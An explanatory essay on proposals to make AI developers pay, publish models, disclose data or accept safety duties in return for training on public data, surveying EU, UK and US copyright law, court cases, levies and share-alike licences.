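# Conditioning access to public training data on reciprocal obligations from AI developers

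## What is public training data, and what might developers owe for using it?

Public training data is AI training material that the public owns, that anyone may copy, or that anyone can read online. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learned from trillions of words of it, including web pages, encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers, old books and a lot of computer code. Developers, the organisations that train these models, have paid for very little of it.

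Several proposals would let developers use public training data only if they give something back. The return might be money, a published model, a list of sources or a commitment to test for dangers. Such an obligation is reciprocal because the developer owes it in exchange for the data. A corporate tax or an ordinary safety law applies to a company whatever data it trained on, so anyone who favours a reciprocal obligation has to explain how using public data strengthens the case for taxing or regulating AI.

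### From web page to weights

Developers start by collecting training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that they combine web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies and archives billions of them, with more carefully chosen sources such as code repositories and digitised books. Most developers publish little about the mixture they use, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes all of its own.

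In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language (they kept only English) cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages by topic and quality, favoured the better ones, and added other sources to reach a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 76% of the tokens came from the general crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code on GitHub. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04%, so a scheme that paid by volume would send them four dollars out of every ten thousand. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a smaller and newer project, also relied heavily on the web, which supplied roughly 80% of its 450 billion tokens.

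During pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the network. Post-training then refines the model with further examples, human ratings or automatic checks. Much of the text used at these later stages is machine-written, though it often starts from public sources too. Olmo 3's later training included 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers made from Reddit posts.

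A model's weights don't store documents as files, so a developer cannot return a text after training, and removing its influence is hard, according to *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Conditions imposed after training therefore have to apply to payment, the model or the product. Weights are also easy to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, and a developer that publishes them cannot recall them. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, come without their training data. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, complicates matters further because a developer can gain much of what the first model learned from public data without using that data directly.

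### Four senses of "public"

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and communicate it to the public. In the EU it lasts for seventy years after the author's death, according to *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing*, a 2025 report by Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues for the French research institute Inria. It covers text, images, video, sound and code and requires no registration, so it applies to most of what people post online. A licence is the owner's permission to use a work in a way that copyright otherwise reserves to them, and it can carry conditions such as a fee or a credit. No developer can negotiate with millions of owners one by one, so some proposals rely on collecting societies. These bodies license works for many rightsholders at once and share out the fees, as they have long done for music on the radio.

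Some data is public because a public body owns it, such as a national statistics office's tables, and that body can set terms on the public's behalf. The European Commission wants to widen this power. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would let public bodies charge "very large enterprises" more for reusing their data and write special conditions into those companies' licences. These conditions would have to be proportionate and based on objective criteria, including economic power, according to the draft clause reproduced in COMMUNIA's *the digital omnibus and open data risks for open projects* (2025). Member states announced their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published a day later, reports that negotiations with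 the European Parliament come next, so the clause is not yet law.

Out-of-copyright material, such as a nineteenth-century novel on Project Gutenberg, has no owner. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a training set made only of public domain and openly licensed text, also counts as public domain works that never had copyright protection, such as US government documents, and works whose owners gave up their rights. No one can license these works, so any condition on their use would have to come from a legislature or from whoever controls access to the scans.

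Wikipedia's text is openly licensed. Its authors keep their copyright but give everyone advance permission to reuse the text, provided that reusers credit the source and release adaptations on the same terms (a share-alike licence). Most of them set these conditions before anyone trained a chatbot. *The Common Pile* acknowledges that an open licence doesn't show that the author had AI training in mind, even if most such licences extend to media "now known or hereafter devised".

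Everything else is only readable online. Anyone can open an unpaywalled newspaper article or a forum post, but the copyright stays with an owner who gave no general permission to copy it. That owner may not be the one who gets paid. Social media users own their posts, but the terms of service automatically license those posts to the platform, which may then sell them. Constantin and colleagues give Reddit's sale of user posts to Google as an example.

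A web crawl mixes pages with different legal statuses. Ettinger and colleagues screened their web pages for spam, length, repetition, language and quality, but none of those steps sorted pages by owner or licence. Most of the pages are probably free to read but not openly licensed, since copyright is automatic and few sites carry an open licence. Some also contain personal data, and European privacy law gives the people concerned separate rights over it.

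### What a developer could owe, and when

Payment is the most familiar obligation, and it ranges from a fee per work to a share of revenue. Openness means releasing a model's weights alone or, as with Olmo 3, also its data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Disclosure is less demanding. ITIF's paper cites a California law, AB 2013, that already requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets. A safety duty might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of risk management as largely voluntary. A condition on data access could therefore give a company's own promises legal force. Openness and safety can conflict, because users can more easily remove the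 safeguards from a model whose weights are published.

Each obligation also needs a moment at which it falls due, and that moment largely settles who ends up bound.

Whoever holds the data can charge AI developers when they collect it. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, has experimented with signals to AI crawlers that a page requires a paid licence. *Mining the commons*, an article on Wikipedia's finances, proposes treating high-volume AI use as privileged commercial activity and charging a "commons levy" on it.

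If obligations apply at training, copying works into a training set triggers them. One option in the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* is to require licensing in all cases. Paul Keller of the European think tank Open Future, writing in Bot Populi in 2026, argues that training is the wrong moment to impose obligations because nobody yet knows what the model will earn, the cost of dealing with every owner is prohibitive, and value is hard to trace to particular works.

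Keller would impose obligations only when a provider puts an AI service on the market. University labs and open research projects would then owe nothing, and a government could reach a foreign company through its local customers. The *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief*, from the University of Southampton, would also tie obligations to commercial supply, making payment, collective bargaining and transparency preconditions for offering AI products to UK consumers. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* describes a similar proposal from Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral. He would charge every commercial provider in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, a share of its revenue. In return, he wants legal protection for training on material accessible online.

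Obligations can also apply to a model's output. When a chatbot looks up a page and uses it to answer a question, the provider knows the source and could pay for each use. Keller would let rightsholders set the terms for such uses. Obligations could instead begin when a developer makes a profit, which is the clearest sign that it can pay, but a developer that spends everything it earns on its next model reports no profit and would owe nothing.

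| Instrument | Who owes | What | To whom | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-interest licence | Developer using the licensed data | Whatever the licence asks: a fee, release on the same terms, disclosure, safety duties | The licensor, or the public | On access to the data, or on release of the model |
| Mandatory release | Developer | Weights, perhaps also data and code | Anyone who wants them | After training, at once or after a delay |
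| Collective licensing | Developer | Licence fees | Rightsholders, through a collecting society | On copying for training, or yearly |
| Levy | Commercial AI provider | A charge, usually a share of revenue | A fund for creators, public media, libraries or public AI | On supply to the market |
| Data dividend | Companies that profit from public data | A share of profit or revenue | The public at large | When the money comes in |

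A public data trust, meaning a public body that holds training data and sets the terms on which developers may use it, could operate several of these at once.

### The case for asking for something back

Keller's essay begins by noting that AI companies drew on the whole open web, including public domain books, open-access research, government data, library collections and decades of ordinary people's writing. They turned this material into commercial products and returned little. Most of the contributors are outside the copyright market, either because they hold no rights that anyone manages or because they chose to share their work freely. A scheme that pays only organised rightsholders would therefore miss most of the people whose work made the models possible. This makes the argument for reciprocity broader than the argument that developers infringe copyright, and it could hold even if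 courts found all training lawful.

Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, describe a "paradox of open", in which sharing freely can weaken concentrated power but, without safeguards, mostly benefits those with the most money and computing capacity. Two people may have the same right to download Common Crawl, but one who owns a data centre can gain more from it. Under this argument, the unequal gain justifies asking developers for something in return, even if no one can be shown to have lost anything.

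The argument about supply is more practical. A model trained in 2026 needs text written in 2026, and somebody has to write and host it. In a late 2025 post, the computer scientist Nick Vincent describes how AI services draw readers and advertising revenue away from the sites they learned from, and how volunteers may lose the will to contribute when their work enriches private firms. Constantin and colleagues report that websites are already blocking crawlers and rewriting their terms to ban scraping, partly because the bots overwhelm their servers. If this continues, less of the web will be open to anyone, including developers. A return payment would then help maintain the sources that developers rely on. How much of the decline is real and whether payment would reverse it are empirical questions.

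Vincent also thinks that developers have selfish reasons to accept stricter rules, because they sell text that others can copy. In his toy example, an American lab is about to lose $5 billion of contracts to a rival that distilled its model. Rules that protect everybody's data would cost the lab $2 billion in back payments and $1 billion for new data, but would still leave it $2 billion better off. The calculation holds only if the rules stop distillation, and a lab that expects to beat its rivals anyway has less reason to accept them.

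### The case for leaving it free

Training doesn't use data up. After a crawler copies a web page, the page is still there for the next reader, whereas a herd grazing on a common pasture leaves less grass for the others. Developers therefore haven't taken anything away in the literal sense. This doesn't refute the supply argument, which is about pages that haven't been written yet.

People have also always been able to learn from published information without owing its authors a share of what they earn from that knowledge. ITIF applies this principle to AI, arguing that governments should act against harmful outputs, such as the exposure of sensitive personal details, but leave developers free to learn from anything publicly available, so long as they respect machine-readable opt-outs. It also argues that a model trained only on licensed archives would learn little about dialects, niche technical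 subjects or casual speech. An industry witness told a UK Parliament committee that companies pay for distinctive data that is not publicly available, but see no reason to pay for public information on which they can legitimately train.

The analogy with a human learner is the weak point in this argument. A student who reads a newspaper doesn't answer a million other people's questions about the news, and a crawler makes copies, which copyright law treats differently from reading. ITIF also warns that restrictions push development abroad, noting that organisations in the United States produced 40 notable models in 2025, against 15 from China and 3 from the European Union. It concedes that access to data is only one of several possible causes. Capital and computing power also differ across those places, so the count is weak evidence about the effect of data rules.

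The public may already be getting its return through AI products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Many of them paid nothing. Free tutoring or legal help from a chatbot could easily be worth more to someone than any payment they would plausibly receive. But people benefit according to how much they use AI, regardless of what they contributed, and their use does not help pay for Wikipedia's servers.

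Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on online learning, objects to the choice of who benefits from a levy. Elected governments can already tax companies and decide what to fund, and a levy with a fixed list of recipients takes part of that decision away from voters. He asks why creators and cultural institutions should come before the people who sweep their floors. The objection is strong against a levy that pays named groups and weaker against a data dividend, which pays everyone. But supporters of a dividend still have to explain why AI companies in particular should fund it.

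Some supporters of open data worry that attaching conditions would make it less open. Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), also by Keller, welcomes the Commission's plan to let public bodies charge the largest companies more, but opposes the companion clause on special licence terms. Open data is useful largely because thousands of datasets carry the same few standard licences, so anyone can combine them without hiring a lawyer. Custom terms for particular companies would make combining them harder. Keller argues that higher fees can correct the imbalance of power without changing the licence.

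## What gives anyone the power to attach a condition?

A condition on training data binds a developer only if using the data without meeting the condition is unlawful, impossible or taxed. For example, a library could print "AI companies must publish their models" at the foot of every page it scans. A developer that can lawfully copy the pages, has access to them and owes no tax for using them would lose nothing by ignoring the notice.

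Making something unlawful may not be enough either. Suppose a licence costs €10 million, and a court would make a developer that copied without one pay €100 million. If the owner has only a 5% chance of proving the copying, the expected penalty is €5 million, half the price of the licence, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy one.

Copyright, contract, technical barriers, market-access law and taxation can each be used to enforce a condition. Authors and publishers hold copyright, whoever hosts the data can use contracts and technical barriers, and only a state can close its market or impose a tax.

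### Copyright and the European opt-out

A crawler has to copy a page before a model can learn from it, so the copyright owner's licence terms normally bind the developer. But copyright law has exceptions that allow some uses without permission, and the owner's terms don't apply to those uses.

For AI training in the EU, the most important copyright exception is Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Miners may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, which they should do in machine-readable form for material online. They cannot opt out of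 a separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

Under Article 4, not opting out counts as permission. A publisher that opts out can refuse developers or sell them a licence on its own terms, while someone who has never heard of the directive gets nothing. The opt-out also works poorly for many who know about it. The person who runs a website controls its machine-readable signals, so a freelance writer may have no say, and a copy of their article on another site may carry no signal. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls current opt-out systems "often impractical".

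It is also unsettled whether Article 4 covers generative AI as fully as developers assume. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's highest court is considering a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini, and the ruling should settle how far the exception extends.

German courts have ruled on both the opt-out and the exception's limits. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset of links to billions of captioned images. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, and a higher court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The website that hosted the picture banned automated copying in ordinary English, but the appeal judges ruled that the ban was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. They allowed a further appeal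 to the Federal Court of Justice. The same ban might well count as machine-readable for a copy made today, since language models can read terms of service.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT print the lyrics of well-known German songs. The judges concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that a memorised text in a model's weights is a copy, and that the mining exception does not cover it. The judgment was first-instance and open to appeal.

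### The British and American rulings

Britain's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company needs permission to train a commercial model there, but it can train the model elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, but dropped the claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that any training had happened in Britain. Getty argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country amounted to importing an infringing copy. The High Court disagreed in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty later won permission to appeal on this point.

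The London and Munich rulings may conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce works nearly word for word, whereas the London judge found no stored copy. If both are right, a country's copyright law covers a model trained abroad only for works the model has memorised. Those are more likely to be famous lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites than ordinary forum posts.

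American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining and no statutory opt-out. Training is lawful without permission if it is fair use, a defence that judges apply case by case by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Three trial judges reached noticeably different positions in 2025:

- In February, Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database to train a competing search tool. Ross's tool was not generative AI. A federal appeal court agreed to review the ruling.
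- In June, William Alsup decided in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought. He refused the defence for millions of pirated books that the company had kept in a central library. Anthropic agreed to settle before any appeal court had ruled on his reasoning.
- Two days after Alsup, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, largely because they had offered no meaningful evidence that the model's output would harm their sales. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

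None of these rulings binds other courts, and the number of lawsuits is still growing. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, counted eight new AI lawsuits in one month (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

If Alsup's reasoning prevails, an American developer that buys one copy of a book needs no further permission to train on it, so the author can't use copyright to attach a condition. Chhabria's reasoning would leave that power with owners who can prove harm to their market, but it would do little for forum users and Wikipedia editors, who have no sales to lose.

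### Contract

A contract can impose terms on material that copyright doesn't protect. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court ruled that the owner of an unprotected database could restrict its use by contract. A contract can also remove the freedom Article 4 gives, since the directive protects only the research exception from contrary terms.

Contracts are a limited source of this power because they bind only the parties to them, and many websites state their terms on a page that a crawler's operator never accepts. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), an American judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The same year, Judge William Alsup dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. He reasoned that X was trying to use contract law to control posts whose copyright belonged to its users, and that federal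 copyright law did not allow this.

Contracts work much better when one party holds something scarce. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that defends the public domain, estimates that at least two million books are unavailable for AI training and other computational uses because of exclusive digitisation agreements, in which an institution gives one company the right to scan and exploit its collection. A public library could use the same bargaining position to ask for public benefits, but only before the scans circulate widely.

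### Technical barriers to crawlers

Site owners can also make copying difficult. The mildest measure is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year such files had put roughly 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, off limits to AI crawlers, and above 28% for the most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the dataset.

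American law forbids breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, but a request in a robots.txt file may not count as such a measure. In late 2025 Sidney Stein, a New York judge, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented one by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

A login page, a paywall or a network that refuses a crawler's requests is a real barrier. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers per visit. Blocking works best when crawlers identify themselves honestly. The European Parliament (2026) wants to require crawlers that fetch pages for live AI answers to identify themselves, and AI companies to keep detailed records of what those crawlers collect.

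Barriers don't affect copies that already exist. If a newspaper blocks every crawler tomorrow, years of its articles will remain in Common Crawl's archive and in developers' own stores. Blocking all automated visitors also shuts out university researchers and web archivists, who aren't the intended targets. Still, a barrier is the only one of the five levers that a small website can use immediately, without a court or a legislature.

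### Market-access law and the Parliament's resolution

A government can decide what companies may sell in its territory. EU toy safety rules apply to toys made in China, and a rule about AI products could likewise apply to a model trained in Oregon.

The EU's AI Act already imposes some obligations of this kind. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including Article 4 opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission can fine providers that do not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recital 106, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, extends the copyright duty to models trained abroad, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself. A voluntary code of practice contains more detailed commitments, but not every provider has signed its copyright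 chapter.

On 10 March 2026 the Parliament called for a much stronger rule in a resolution on copyright and generative AI, adopted by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its central territorial claim is that EU copyright law should apply to any generative model on the EU market, regardless of where the developer copied works to train it. Models whose developers had not respected copyright would be barred from the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU copyright law and generative AI* (2026), describes the proposal as replacing a place-of-origin principle with a market-of-destination principle.

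The European Parliament is inconsistent about whether EU copyright law already covers training abroad. Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law governs acts on its own territory. In one paragraph the Parliament wants courts and regulators to interpret territoriality so that it covers foreign training, but in a recital it holds that the principle "must be adapted". The recital seems closer to the truth. A copy a developer makes in Oregon is an act in Oregon, so applying EU copyright law to it probably requires new legislation. The Parliament limits both passages to what EU and international law permit.

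Much of the rest of the resolution would strengthen rightsholders. The Parliament asks for voluntary collective licences in each sector and an official opt-out register at the EU's Intellectual Property Office. AI services would need express consent to use protected news articles when answering questions, and would compensate outlets from which they demonstrably divert traffic and revenue. It also wants payment for past uses of protected works, and a presumption that a provider used them if it has not met its transparency duties. It rejects a single flat-rate licence for training, and it wants research and education to remain unrestricted. It offers much less to publicly available resources such as online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives, asking the Commission to assess whether they remain sustainable but proposing no payment for them.

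None of this binds the European Commission, which has the power to propose EU legislation. The Commission welcomes the resolution in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), but that doesn't commit it to anything. LexisNexis reported in *EU copyright and AI* (2026) that in March the head of the Commission's copyright unit thought it was too early to say whether a new law was needed.

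The Commission has since begun reviewing the rules. It issued a call for evidence on 13 May and may propose legislation during 2027, according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright Law*, a notice from Greece's copyright organisation, OPI. The review could help either side, since the law firm CMS describes the Commission as considering both payment for rightsholders and easier access to protected content for AI developers. A more detailed consultation, which the Commission announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, closed on 3 November.

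National governments have pressed for faster action. In May, eight asked for a thorough assessment of EU copyright law (Council of the EU, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework*, 2026). By 17 November, Germany and ten other countries were calling for new legislation (Euronews, *‘Time for action’*, 2026). By the culture ministers' meeting on 20 November, fifteen countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, wanted a proposal as soon as possible (Schlinger, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, 2026). AI providers gain no new duties from this call until the Commission proposes a law and the EU adopts it (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026).

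On 3 December, Teraz.sk reported in *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) that thirteen countries had asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Germany led the appeal, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). Germany also submitted a paper on 27 November that, as Mills describes it, would require companies to comply with EU copyright rules wherever they trained a model. This requirement is close to the Parliament's position, so the territorial rule now has some support among governments.

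Control over market access gives a government power over a developer only to the extent that the developer needs that market. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe has good reason to comply, while one that publishes weights from abroad and sells nothing there has much less to lose. This power does not depend on copyright, so a legislature could require safety tests or published weights from every provider, whatever data it used, although such a rule would no longer be reciprocal.

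### Taxation

A government can tax a company that profits from a text without establishing who owns the text. France could charge AI providers a share of their French revenue whether they had trained on *Le Monde*, on Victor Hugo or on no French text at all. A tax therefore avoids most of the legal disputes over fair use, opt-outs and the place of training.

A company can pay the tax and carry on as before, so a government that wants anything besides money has to offer relief, such as a lower rate for developers that publish their training data. It also has to withstand pressure from abroad. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. An EU-wide tax would generally need the agreement of all 27 member states, though each can tax on its own.

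### Three pages and a developer abroad

A Californian company might crawl a nineteenth-century French novel, a news article whose publisher has opted out, and a Wikipedia page. It might then train a model on them in Oregon and sell a chatbot in France.

The novel is out of copyright, so copyright gives nobody power over it. A library that holds the only scan could keep it behind a login and make the company sign a contract, but if Project Gutenberg has the same text, the company can get it there instead. The Parliament's territorial rule would change nothing, because there is no copyright to respect. The AI Act's training summary still has to cover such material in general terms. A legislature could create a new right over old works. Several EU countries already restrict the use of out-of-copyright artworks through their heritage laws, and COMMUNIA wants the EU to end those restrictions.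 France could tax the chatbot's revenue without creating any such right.

The publisher of the news article has a stronger position, though not as strong as its opt-out suggests. Within the EU, the company would need a licence to copy the article for commercial training. In the United States, an opt-out doesn't decide the matter, and the company can argue fair use. The publisher's terms bind the company if it subscribed, and a paywall may keep its crawler out. The AI Act requires a policy for respecting opt-outs, which gives the Commission some influence but doesn't get the publisher paid. Under the Parliament's rule, the company would have to obtain a licence or keep the model out of France, and the publisher could ask for money, credit or anything else. A French tax would also reach the company, but the publisher would receive money only if the government passed it on.

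Wikipedia's share-alike terms have limited force because their Creative Commons licence does not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. In Europe, a company could copy a page for training under Article 4 without meeting the licence's conditions, provided nobody has opted the page out. Successful reliance on fair use would have the same effect in America. The Parliament's rule would not help the editors much, since applying EU law to training in Oregon would also mean applying Article 4. Blocking crawlers achieves little because the whole encyclopaedia is available to download. Wikipedia's host can sell a faster and more reliable feed, but a company that doesn't want one can take the free copy. A tax could collect money from the company, some of which could go to Wikipedia.

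A public body can more easily control data it owns before publishing it. A statistics office can refuse access, sign contracts or use whatever copyright it holds. Once it has put its tables online under an open licence, it is in much the same position as Wikipedia.

| Lever | Owned by a public body | Out of copyright | Openly licensed | Only readable online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | Only where the body holds rights and no exception applies | No | Weakly, because exceptions override the licence | In the EU after an opt-out; in the US if fair use fails |
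| Contract | Yes, before publication | Only for scarce scans | Only for extra services | Only against those who accept the terms |
| Technical barriers | Yes, before publication | Only until another copy appears | Hardly, since anyone may share copies | Yes, for new pages |
| Market-access law | Yes, if a legislature writes the duty | Yes, but not through the Parliament's copyright rule | Yes, but the copyright rule adds little | Yes, and the copyright rule would add most here |
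| Taxation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Copyright therefore gives the most power to publishers who opt out and the least to the public over old books and freely shared writing. A government that wants a return on that material has to tax AI companies, regulate their products, or control a collection that developers can't get elsewhere.

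## Can a public-interest licence make developers give something back?

Wikipedia's editors license their work on the condition that anyone who publishes an adapted article does so on the same share-alike terms. This condition probably doesn't extend to AI models trained on the articles, though if it did, developers would have to let everyone use those models, without any new legislation. Several groups have therefore written licences and contracts that cover AI training directly. These have a better chance of working, mostly where the licensor holds material that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

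### How share-alike works for text and software

Suppose a teacher translates a Wikipedia article into Welsh and puts the translation on her website. She needs the copyright owner's permission both to translate the text and to publish the translation. Wikipedia's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), gives that permission on condition that the Welsh version carries the same licence, so that other people can copy and improve it. If she reserves all rights instead, she is acting without permission and infringes the copyright in the original. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) bases its whole analysis on the principle that the condition has force only where ignoring it would infringe copyright.

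Programmers invented share-alike licensing in the 1980s. Under the best-known such licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a modified program must supply its source code on the same terms. In 2004 a Munich court enforced the GPL against a company that sold network equipment, so share-alike terms can hold up in ordinary cases.

Under the GPL, the duty to share source code arises only when a program is distributed, so a company that modifies a GPL program and runs it only on its own servers owes nothing, even if millions of people use the service. A later variant, the Affero GPL, extends the duty to modified programs that people use over a network. CC BY-SA has no such clause, which matters a great deal for AI models offered as online services.

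### Applying it to a model trained on Wikipedia

A company might download the English Wikipedia, train a model on it and sell a chatbot. Share-alike would bind the company only if the copying needed permission, the model or its answers count as adaptations of the articles, the company has shared those adaptations with the public, and someone is in a position to sue.

In the EU, the text and data mining exception usually allows the copying anyway, so the licence's terms don't apply. Szkalej and Senftleben point out that an opt-out would make the terms apply to commercial developers. They admit this is hard to reconcile with Creative Commons' principle that its licences should never reduce the freedoms the law already gives. In *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, Luth (2024) describes a practical obstacle. Only a rightsholder can opt out,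 and Wikipedia's editors keep the rights to their text rather than transferring them to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopaedia. One editor's opt-out would presumably cover only that editor's sentences.

Even if the copying did need permission, the model would also have to be an adaptation. The licence defines adapted material as material derived from the original and modified in a way that requires the owner's permission. Szkalej and Senftleben read this as a test of whether protected parts of the original still "shimmer through". They think a trained model will usually fail this test, because nobody can find an editor's choice of words in the large collection of numbers that makes up its weights. Memorised text is the exception. If a model can recite the opening of an article, its weights contain a copy of that opening, according to the reasoning of the Munich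 court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics. It is far from clear that a few memorised paragraphs would make the whole model an adaptation.

If a model were instead an adaptation of everything in its training set, developers could face conflicting licences. Many works carry a different share-alike licence that forbids commercial use. A developer that had trained on both kinds of text would have to permit commercial use of the model under one licence and forbid it under the other, so it could not lawfully publish the model.

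The licence's reliance on sharing is its worst fit for AI. According to a Creative Commons primer, the share-alike condition applies only when someone publicly shares a work or an adaptation of it. The company in the example keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access. Even if its model counted as an adaptation, the company could therefore have no obligations under this condition, while a rival that published its weights would have to comply.

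The chatbot's answers are a better target, because the mining exception covers only the training. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, sums up the Hungarian publisher's case against Google as one where training is allowed but outputs may infringe, though the EU's highest court has yet to rule. Copyright protects wording, not facts. A chatbot can tell a user in a fresh sentence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 without taking anything that belongs to the editors, but it does take their work if it prints or translates three paragraphs of the article. Luth gives an uncredited translation as an example of a likely breach. Share-alike would then apply only to those three paragraphs, so the company would not have to share its model.

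The licence fits published datasets much better. Someone who posts a cleaned-up collection of Wikipedia articles is sharing the articles themselves, so the text has to stay under CC BY-SA. Szkalej and Senftleben raise, but do not adopt, the possible argument that a developer who trains on such a collection without accepting the share-alike duty lacks the "lawful access" that the EU's text and data mining exceptions require.

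### Who could sue, and what they could win

An editor who sued would have to show that the model or its answers reproduced that editor's own contribution, in an article that hundreds of other people may have changed since. In the United States, an editor would normally have to register the copyright before suing, and could not claim fixed statutory damages if the copying began before registration. Ordinary damages for text its author gives away would probably be small.

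Even a successful lawsuit wouldn't normally force a developer to open its model. Share-alike is a condition of the licence, so a developer that breaks it infringes copyright, and the usual remedies are an order to stop and a payment. The developer could comply with the order by filtering the offending answers or retraining without the articles, so a court would have no obvious reason to make it publish its weights.

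The Wikimedia Foundation could not bring a case on the editors' behalf. Luth reports that the Foundation told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that some developers seemed to be breaking the attribution and share-alike terms. It supports the use of Wikipedia for training and encourages developers to release their models openly, but cannot require them to.

The closest thing to a test is a lawsuit that programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code. They sued partly because Copilot could reproduce code without the accompanying licence terms. By mid-2024 the judge had dismissed most of the claims, but not those for breach of open-source licences.

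### Licences written for AI

Szkalej and Senftleben would repair the share-alike chain by putting the missing duties in a new licence. Owners would first opt out of the mining exception, so that a commercial developer needed their permission. The licence would then grant broad permission to train. In exchange, owners could require the developer to publish the trained model on share-alike terms, to bind its customers by contract so that the share-alike duty also covered the chatbot's answers, or both. Because the licence would cover the model explicitly, nobody would have to prove that a model is an adaptation, and a clause could cover models that stay on a company's servers. The scheme depends on the opt-out, so it would do little against a developer that trains in the United States and wins on fair use. Thousands of editors would also have to act together.

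Other designs make finer distinctions about what a developer may do. Chandrasekhar's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* describes the Montreal licence, which has separate rights to test a model on the data, do research with it, sell the model's outputs and sell the model. An owner could grant the research rights for free and charge for the commercial ones.

Some licences require restraint or information from users. After it emerged in 2019 that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from openly licensed photographs on Flickr, Creative Commons said that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. Ethical-use licences are nonetheless an attempt to use copyright to prevent harm. The Hippocratic License bans uses that violate human rights. OpenRAIL licences ban listed uses, such as discrimination or military applications, and require each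 user to pass the bans on to the next. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion released their models under licences of this type in 2022. Those licences bound the models' users but secured nothing from the developers, who had written the terms.

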